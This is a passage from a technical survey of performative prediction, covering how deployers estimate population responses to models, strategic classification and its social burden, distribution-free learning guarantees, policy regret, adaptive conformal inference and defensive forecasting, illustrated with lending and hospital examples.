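Another option is for the deployer to estimate the population's response only near its current model. The slope of the performative risk is the sum of two parts, the direct effect of changing the model on the current population and the effect of the population's response. At the lender's forecast of 10%, the direct effect is zero, which is why retraining stops there. But raising the forecast by one point raises the default rate by 0.4 points, and each extra point of defaults adds 0.008 to the loss of a 10% forecast. The response therefore adds 0.4 × 0.008 = 0.0032 to the loss per point of forecast, which makes the total slope 0.32. Because the slope is positive, the lender would reduce its risk by lowering its forecast slightly.

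To estimate R's slope of 0.4, the lender could forecast 9% for some borrowers and 11% for others and compare their default rates, 9.6% and 10.4%. With 10,000 borrowers in each group, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.21, half the slope. Forecasts of 5% and 15% would reduce the standard error to 0.04, but they would expose borrowers to a larger change in price and bias the estimate if the response curved between them.

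*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to models with many parameters. At each step, the deployer tries the current model and two altered versions for every parameter, one with that parameter slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. A model with 50 parameters therefore requires 101 deployments per step. The deployer must know what type of distribution the data follow, such as a Poisson distribution for daily sales, but not how that distribution depends on the model.

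Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, drop the assumption about the type of distribution. Their method, PTRO, repeats these steps:

1. Deploy the current model and collect cases.
2. Deploy one slightly altered version per parameter, and calculate the current model's loss on the population that each version produces. The differences estimate the effect of the response.
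3. Predict the risk of nearby models by adding this effect to their loss on the current cases.
4. Deploy the model with the lowest predicted risk within a limited distance of the current one, called the trust region.
5. Keep the new model if the risk falls by a large enough share of the predicted amount. Otherwise, return to the old model and shrink the trust region.

If the lender starts from a forecast of 10% with a trust region of 5 points, it next tries a forecast of 5%. The method predicts that risk will fall by 0.0135, and it actually falls by 0.0155, so the lender keeps the new forecast and widens the trust region.

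PTRO requires the risk to change smoothly with the model and extreme losses to be rare enough. Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PTRO reaches a model where the slope of the performative risk is close to zero. That model may be the best only among similar models. Each step takes two more deployments than the model has parameters, so a model with 50 parameters needs 52 deployments per step. Under their bounds on sample size, halving the permitted slope takes 64 times as many samples in total, though their experiments suggest that these bounds are pessimistic.

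Du and colleagues compared PTRO with other methods on credit and income data with simulated responses. When everyone responded in the same linear way, methods that fitted a response model did better than PTRO. When two groups responded in opposite directions, PTRO came closest to a slope of zero for the same number of samples, and the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues ended further from zero than it started. Du and colleagues acknowledge that trial deployments may affect people even if the deployer later rejects the model.

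### Ruling out models without deploying them

Searching in small steps can end at a model that is only locally the best. To find the best overall, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) adapted bandit methods, which choose each trial according to how much is still uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the central idea. After deploying θ_t, the deployer has data from D(θ_t), on which it can calculate the loss of any other model θ′. The performative risk of θ′ can differ from this loss only because of the response, so it lies within

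(loss of θ′ on D(θ_t)) ± Lε × (distance between θ′ and θ_t).

If the lower end of this range is above the risk of a model already tried, the deployer can discard θ′.

Suppose the lender knows that its ε is at most 0.4. With enough data to ignore sampling error, a trial of 10% rules out every forecast above 50%. After a trial of zero, only forecasts between 20% and 40% could still be better, and a trial of 30% rules those out, so three trials are enough to prove that zero is optimal. But if the lender sets its limit on ε too low, it may discard the best forecast without trying it.

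This works less well for larger models. In the worst case, the average excess risk over T deployments shrinks as T to the power −1/(d + 2), where d is the number of model parameters. For a model with 10 parameters, halving the average excess risk takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

### What a deployer can learn without trials

Trials are unnecessary if the deployer already knows how people will respond. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, ask which sets of classifiers remain learnable when the chosen classifier changes the outcomes. A set is learnable if, for any population, an algorithm with enough data will very probably find a classifier nearly as good as the best one in the set. They mainly study responses in which the chance of the outcome, p, becomes

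a₁p + a₂ if the classifier predicts the outcome, and a₃p + a₄ if it doesn't.

If the deployer knows these four numbers, it can estimate any classifier's performative risk from data collected before deployment. Kirev and colleagues prove that every set learnable without a response remains learnable with this response. If the response can be arbitrary, learning from the original data is impossible.

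In one of their examples, a bad prognosis causes stress that makes a disease more likely to progress. If a bad prognosis raises the chance of progression from p to 0.8p + 0.2 and a good prognosis leaves it at p, the classifier with the lowest error rate predicts progression whenever p is above about 44%, instead of 50%. A patient with a 46% chance therefore gets a bad prognosis, which raises the chance to 57% and makes the prediction more likely to be right than wrong. The classifier is learnable and optimal, but a good prognosis would have been better for the patient.

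In general, a deployer that doesn't know how the population will respond can't avoid trial deployments by using a cleverer algorithm. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves this even for the easier goal of stability. The proof turns an ordinary convex optimisation problem into a performative prediction problem in which each deployment reveals the value and slope of a function at a single point. Known lower limits on the number of points an optimiser must examine therefore also apply to the number of deployments.

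| Approach | Deployments | What the deployer has to know | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the response, then optimise | A range of models at the start | The form of the response | It may choose a bad model, and more data won't help |
| Perturb each parameter (Hamaguchi and colleagues) | 2d + 1 per step | The type of distribution | The estimated slope may point the wrong way |
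| Trust region (Du and colleagues) | d + 2 per step | That risk changes smoothly | Predicted improvements may fail, and it may reject many trials |
| Confidence bounds | Few for one parameter, very many for a large model | A limit on sensitivity | It may discard the best model untried |
| Original data only (Kirev and colleagues) | None before launch | How predictions change outcomes | The estimated risk is wrong |

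### Training against strategic behavior

Strategic classification is a special case in which the deployer predicts the response from people's costs and benefits. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose original credit score is at least 600. Acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, and raising the score costs 0.04 per point without making anyone more likely to repay. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 50 points, so with a cut-off of 600, everyone who started at 550 or above gets in. A lender that anticipates this sets the cut-off at 650, which only those who started at 600 or above will reach, and its decisions are accurate again.

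The cost of this accuracy falls on creditworthy applicants. Those who started between 600 and 650 now have to raise their scores to get a loan that they already deserved. Milli and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden and define it as

the average, over people with a positive outcome, of the lowest cost at which they can get a positive decision.

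If 300 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 650, they need an average of 25 more points to reach 650, at an average cost of 1. The social burden therefore rises from 0 to 0.3 per creditworthy applicant. Milli and colleagues find a general trade-off between the accuracy an institution gains by guarding against strategic behavior and the burden on individuals.

The burden can also be unequal. If raising a score costs 0.08 per point for applicants with little spare cash, they can raise theirs by at most 25 points. The lender then rejects creditworthy applicants in this group who started between 600 and 625. A cut-off of 625 would be right for this group, but with it the lender would also approve wealthier applicants who started at 575.

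The assumption that everyone responds perfectly makes the problem worse. If half of the 300 applicants don't know how to raise their scores, a cut-off of 650 rejects 150 creditworthy people. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Jagadeesan and colleagues also found in 2021 that assuming perfectly rational applicants leads to the optimal rule with the highest social burden, compared with a broad range of other assumptions about behavior. Allowing for noise in people's responses gives less conservative rules.

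### Reducing the harm

One reply is to reward improvement instead of gaming. If applicants who raise their scores from 550 to 600 become as likely to repay as those who started at 600, the lender can leave the cut-off at 600, and applicants who were already above it don't have to do anything to qualify. But the lender has to know which features cause repayment, and this approach doesn't help people who lack the means to improve.

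A deployer can also add the harm to its loss. Miller and colleagues write that in social settings the loss has to balance accuracy against a classifier's side effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a default, which costs the lender money and also makes the borrower poorer. The result depends heavily on how much weight the deployer gives the harm. If the lender counts each default in the riskier group as 1, the same as the worst possible forecasting mistake, the optimal forecast falls only from 100% to 83%, and 89% of those borrowers still default.

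Changing the decision is more direct. The lender's forecast both describes how many people will default and sets the price, which affects how many do. If the lender keeps the ordinary group on the cheapest loans and forecasts 6%, the forecast is accurate and its risk is 0.0564, lower than the 0.06 of the "optimal" forecast. In the riskier group, the cheapest loans with an accurate forecast of 60% have a risk of 0.24, far above 0.05, but they prevent 350 defaults per 1,000 borrowers. The risk is higher only because it is harder to predict who will default when fewer people do. If the lender cannot afford such loans, it could compare smaller loans or refusals by their effects on profits and borrowers rather than by how predictable they make the outcome.

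Limiting the deployer's power would reduce what it can gain by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain conditions, a firm that replaces the model that best fits the current population with the optimal one gains at most a constant times its performative power. A firm without such power can therefore do no better than fit the current population. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. Few real services are perfect substitutes, and a patient in hospital or a pupil at a state school may have no alternative. Limiting power would also prevent beneficial steering, such as keeping loans cheap to avoid defaults.

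### When modelling the response is worth the effort

Jessica Hullman, in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, asks when a developer should estimate how people react to predictions and adjust the model accordingly. She notes that Perdomo and colleagues don't address this, because they start from cases where such reactions matter. But the reasoning behind their bound on the distance between stable and optimal models also limits how much a deployer can gain:

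PR(stable) − PR(optimal) ≤ L²ε² / (2γ).

For the lender, this limit is 0.04, and the actual gain is 0.03. If the response were a tenth as strong, with ε at 0.04, the limit would be 0.0004. Because the limit depends on the square of ε, a deployer with a weak response can retrain as usual and lose almost nothing. It therefore makes sense to measure the strength of the response in a randomised trial before adopting any of these methods.

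Adjusting for people's response may not be worth the effort if data are scarce, even when the response is strong. Tsoy and colleagues simulated a forecaster who knew exactly how people would respond but had to estimate the starting average from a sample. Adjusting for the response sometimes gave a higher loss than ignoring it in small samples, because the adjustment magnified the sampling error, but this happened less often as the sample grew. Adjusting is also more likely to be worthwhile if people respond to only a few quantities. Du and colleagues suggest that if applicants can change only three of a model's fifty features, it may be enough to test changes related to those three.

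The limit on the gain depends on using the right value of ε, which may be much larger than it seems. Hullman gives the example of staff who decide how to use a model's predictions. If an update conflicts with what they expect, they may stop trusting the model and make every decision themselves, even if the update was small and made the model more accurate. A deployer that has measured how staff respond to one minor change can't assume they will respond to the next one the same way.

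## Guarantees that do not assume a population distribution

All the methods so far rely on probability distributions. Ordinary tests assume one for the whole population, and the distribution map assumes one for each model. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan objected that the population distribution changes while people use it. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, go further and deny that a true distribution ever existed. In the 2026 version of the paper, they argue that nobody who makes predictions about people should assume one, even as an idealisation.

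### Whom the distribution describes

To defend the table, the lender could define the true chance of default for people with features x as the share who default among all such borrowers over twenty years, including those it has no records of. Höltgen and Williamson reply that this share depends on choices that usually go unstated, such as whether to count ten years or twenty. The choice matters most when the lender records many features, because few people then share any one combination. In their example, only three people among millions have a certain very high income and other favourable features, and two of them happen to default. By this count, the true chance of default is two thirds, but it would make little sense to refuse the next such applicant for that reason, because the lender wants a pattern that holds across many borrowers.

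Höltgen and Williamson tested how much the choice of training period matters by predicting income from US census data. They trained one model on data from 2017 and another on data from 2014 to 2017, then compared them on people from 2018. For their tuned models in the four largest states, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%, but accuracy hardly differed. Comparing accuracy would therefore not have helped anyone choose between the two periods.

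### Learning theory for a finite population

A test on some borrowers can predict a rule's performance on others even if there is no true distribution. Höltgen and Williamson explain this by counting the ways to divide a finite group. Suppose a rule is wrong about 4 of 20 borrowers and the lender tests 10 of the 20. The lender can choose those 10 in 184,756 ways, and in 91% of them the error rates in the two halves differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the rule is wrong about 400 of 2,000 borrowers and the lender tests half, the two error rates differ by at most 4 points in about 98% of the possible choices. These percentages are shares of the possible choices, so they don't require the assumption that the borrowers came from a distribution.

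The same approach works when the lender uses the training cases to choose among many rules. Let l be the number of training cases and k the number of remaining cases, with k at least as large as l. Let h be the VC dimension of the set of rules, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Höltgen and Williamson adapt a classical theorem by Vladimir Vapnik to show that the share of draws in which any rule's error rate on the remaining cases differs from its training error by more than ε is less than

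9 × (2l)^h / h! × exp(−ε²l/4).

Rules that separate two groups with a straight line on two features have a VC dimension of 3. For these rules, with 65,000 training cases and a margin of 5 points, the bound is below 1%. As the number of remaining cases approaches infinity, the theorem becomes Vapnik's, so the mathematics is mostly unchanged.

The bound holds for most draws, but the lender has only one, with last year's borrowers as the training cases and next year's as the remaining cases. This is not a typical way to divide the group. Treating every draw as equally likely is an additional assumption, as Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge. The theorem also takes each person's outcome as fixed before the draw. If the chosen rule sets next year's prices, the remaining borrowers' outcomes depend on which rule the lender picks, so there is no single set of cases to divide. The finite-population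 version therefore, like a silent trial, does not account for the rule's effect on outcomes.

### The distribution as an idealisation

Höltgen and Williamson accept that assuming a true distribution can be useful, even if the assumption is wrong, for gambling devices, where the frequencies are stable, and perhaps for language. They object to it in social settings because it makes a model look more objective than it is. For example, the Austrian public employment service developed a model to help allocate job training. When critics attacked it, the service answered that the model's predictions followed people's real chances on the labour market as far as possible. If real chances exist, a low error rate suggests that the model is close to them, and the choice of features or period is a technical detail. Otherwise, the service has to justify those choices. Höltgen and Williamson cite research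 in which models with nearly the lowest possible loss, trained on the same features, disagreed about individuals by 20 to 40 percentage points.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that the distribution is real, but less reason to avoid calculating with it. A lender can still use its probabilities to calculate a margin of error, provided it states which borrowers and years they describe. Some probabilities are real enough because the lender creates them. When it assigns prices by lottery, it knows each borrower's chance of getting each price, whatever one thinks about the borrowers' chances of default. The margin of error in a randomised trial can therefore be based on the lottery's probabilities alone.

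The objection applies more strongly to the distribution map than to the single table, because the lender will never deploy most of the models the map covers. Those models have no borrowers to count, so their distributions cannot be defined by counting.

### Regret

Research on online learning avoids the assumption altogether. In each round, a learner makes a prediction, sees the outcome and suffers a loss. The outcomes may follow any pattern or none. Since no method can promise a small loss on every sequence, researchers compare the learner with a set of fixed rules:

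regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best fixed rule on the same data.

Some algorithms keep regret small on every possible sequence of outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives one for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss. After T rounds, its average loss exceeds that of the best of N forecasters by at most ln(N)/(2T), which is 0.0023 for 100 forecasters and 1,000 rounds. The bound holds even if an opponent sees each prediction before choosing the outcome.

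When the data respond to the learner, however, a learner can have low regret and still make bad decisions. Suppose a lender can use rule A, which sets high prices, or rule B, which sets low ones, and each month's borrowers react to the previous month's prices. The lender's average loss is 0.2 if it always uses A and 0.1 if it always uses B. But B would lose 0.3 on borrowers who are reacting to A's prices, because more of them default than B predicts. A lender that uses A for 1,000 months has a total loss of 200. B would have lost 300 on the same data, so the lender has no regret. If it had used B throughout, it would have lost only 100.

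Trying B for one month raises the loss to 0.3, because that month's borrowers are still reacting to A. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that regret compares the learner with an impossible rival, one that plays a different action while the world keeps reacting to the learner's. A learner with low regret may therefore be, in their words, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad" by producing data on which they all do badly.

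The rival's loss resembles the decoupled performative risk that a silent trial estimates, which is the loss of one model on the population that another produces. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data its deployment produces, so its deployer also has no regret, but the model can also be a poor choice.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose comparing the learner with what would have happened if it had used another rule from the start. Write X₁, …, X_t for the rules that the learner has used up to round t, and f_t(X₁, …, X_t) for its loss in that round. Then

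policy regret = sum of f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − smallest sum, over fixed rules y, of f_t(y, …, y).

In the example, staying with A gives a policy regret of 200 − 100 = 100, which is how much the lender actually loses by not using B. If earlier choices don't affect the data, policy regret and ordinary regret are the same.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every possible response. Arora and colleagues prove this with a population that never forgets the first round. Suppose one of two rules offends customers so badly that, if the lender starts with it, the loss is 1 in every later round whatever the lender does. If the lender starts with the other rule, the loss is always 0. A lender that chooses its first rule by coin toss has an expected loss of about 500 over 1,000 rounds, while starting with the second rule would give a loss of 0. The lender's ordinary regret is zero, because after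 the first round every rule does equally well.

Stronger guarantees are possible if the population remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues modify an existing algorithm to keep each choice for a block of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m. The algorithm receives only the average loss at the end of each block. If the lender switches from rule A to rule B for a ten-month block, it loses 0.3 in the first month and 0.1 in each of the other nine. The average is 0.12, so B now looks better than A. This is the same idea as waiting for borrowers to finish responding before retraining.

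If the original algorithm's ordinary regret after J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the version with blocks is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is larger than the original regret because the algorithm learns only once per block. The second term covers the rounds at the start of each block when the population is still reacting to the previous choice.

Suppose R(J) is √J and the population remembers one round. With 1,000 rounds and blocks of 10, the bound is 100 + 100 + 10 = 210, or 0.21 per round, which is more than the difference between A and B. With a million rounds and blocks of 100, the bound falls to 0.02 per round. A website might have that many rounds, but a lender that changes its prices monthly won't. The lender would also need reason to believe that its customers forget.

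### Prediction sets that adjust to their misses

Some guarantees hold for any sequence without comparing the learner to other predictors. Suppose a hospital forecasts the number of emergency patients each day and wants to publish a range that contains the true number on 90% of days. With conformal prediction, the hospital records how far off its past forecasts were. If 90% of them were within 30 patients and today's forecast is 200, it publishes a range of 170 to 230. That range has close to a 90% chance of containing the true number if the past days and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the days is equally likely. An epidemic breaks that condition, and so do patients who stay away because the published range looks high.

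Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after each result. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and let err_t be 1 if the range on day t misses and 0 if it doesn't. The hospital uses the range that would have missed a share α_t of past days, then updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by half a point. One miss therefore balances nine hits. If α_t drops below 0, the method includes every possible number and can't miss. If α_t exceeds 1, the range is empty and has to miss. These two rules keep α_t between −γ and 1 + γ.

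The guarantee follows by adding up the updates. Over T days, the total change in α_t is γ times the sum of (α − err_t), and this change can't be larger than the permitted range allows. So

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With α₁ = 10%, γ = 0.05 and 1,000 days, the bound is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the hospital's ranges miss on between 8.1% and 11.9% of days. The proof requires no assumption about where the patient numbers come from, so the result also holds if people react to the published range.

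Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 because larger steps make the ranges fluctuate more. With that step, the bound after 1,000 days is 18 percentage points, though actual performance can be much better. They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and compared it with ranges that kept α_t at 10%. For Fannie Mae, the fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed near its target on average over two-year periods. The adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks.

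*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to the average over the whole stream. Misses can cluster, and with a step size of 0.05, the same argument allows up to 32 in 100 consecutive days. Those misses could fall during an epidemic, when the hospital most needs the forecast.

A hospital could also meet the target without forecasting anything. If it publishes a range that includes every possible number on nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth, exactly 10% of its ranges miss. Perdomo and Recht describe a version for a forecaster who must name a number each day so that the outcome is at or below it 90% of the time. The forecaster names the highest possible number whenever the share of successes so far is 90% or less, and the lowest possible number otherwise, without ever looking at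 an outcome. After 1,000 days, the success rate is within 0.09 points of 90%, a much tighter bound than the adaptive method's 1.9 points.

Adaptive conformal inference uses the outcomes, and its ranges can be narrow when the forecast is good. But if people react in ways that ruin the forecast, the method keeps the miss rate near 10% by widening the ranges, so a steady miss rate is no evidence that the forecast still works. The hospital should also monitor the width of the ranges.

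Perdomo and Recht also give a method that keeps the success rate close to its target within chosen groups of cases and forecasts, which rules out the trick with extreme numbers. This stronger guarantee requires a mild assumption, that each outcome comes from a distribution that isn't too concentrated near any one value. The distribution can change every round and depend on everything that happened before.

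### Forecasting by correcting past errors

These methods belong to a family called defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. A defensive forecaster chooses each prediction to offset its past errors, whatever happens next. In the simplest case, the goal is for the average forecast of a daily event to match how often the event happens. The forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts, forecasts 1 if the total is above zero, and forecasts 0 otherwise. The first forecast is therefore 0, and each later one repeats the previous day's outcome. After 1,000 days, the average forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of the event's observed frequency. But if the event happens every other day, beginning with the first, every forecast is wrong.

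Richer versions correct errors within groups and at different forecast levels. For each new case, the forecaster does the following:

1. For any candidate forecast p, add up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases and forecasts similar to the present ones. Call the total S(p).
2. If S(1) is zero or more, forecast 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, forecast 0.
3. If neither holds, search for a p between 0 and 1 at which S(p) is zero, and forecast that.

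For example, if outcomes have been higher than forecasts in similar cases, a forecast of 1 keeps the new error from adding to the shortfall. The average error, under any weighting the method covers, then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) applies this to forecasts that change outcomes. It goes beyond the 1954 argument by proving that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated predictions even when the response is discontinuous. The forecaster runs an online method, keeps the prediction rule from each round, and picks one at random for every new case.

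Randomising resolves the earlier example in which every driver takes the bridge if the forecast is below one half and avoids it otherwise. The traffic service can forecast 49.9% on a randomly chosen half of the days and 50.1% on the rest. The average forecast is then 50%, and drivers fill the bridge on half of the days. Rounded to the nearest percent, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, although anyone who sees the unrounded forecast can tell whether the bridge will fill that day.

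Perdomo also shows that forecasts calibrated in this way are performatively stable but can have the highest performative risk of all. The lender's stable forecast of 50% in the earlier example was calibrated in this way, yet no other forecast had a higher risk. The theorem still uses a distribution map, in which features come from a fixed distribution and outcomes depend on the features and the forecast.

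Perdomo and Recht argue that defensive forecasting loses little when the data come from a fixed distribution, even though it is designed to guard against an opponent. A forecaster can convert the online method into an ordinary trained model whose expected excess loss, compared with the best of N rules, is at most a constant times ln(N)/n after n cases. No method can improve on the 1/n rate.

Höltgen and Williamson, responding to Perdomo's result and related work, write that such calibration guarantees ensure only that a forecaster predicts the base rate in each predefined group, and that regret guarantees only limit how much worse it does than particular alternatives. Without assumptions about the future, nobody can say how good the predictions will be in absolute terms.

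Perdomo and Recht argue that these guarantees are only as useful as the baseline they use for comparison, and that no algorithm can ensure the baseline is good. They note that a constant forecast of one half is perfectly calibrated on a random string with equal numbers of ones and zeros, but useless for making decisions. Similarly, a lender that does as well as the best of 100 pricing rules has gained little if all 100 drive its borrowers into default. Finding a better rule takes knowledge of borrowers that no regret bound provides.
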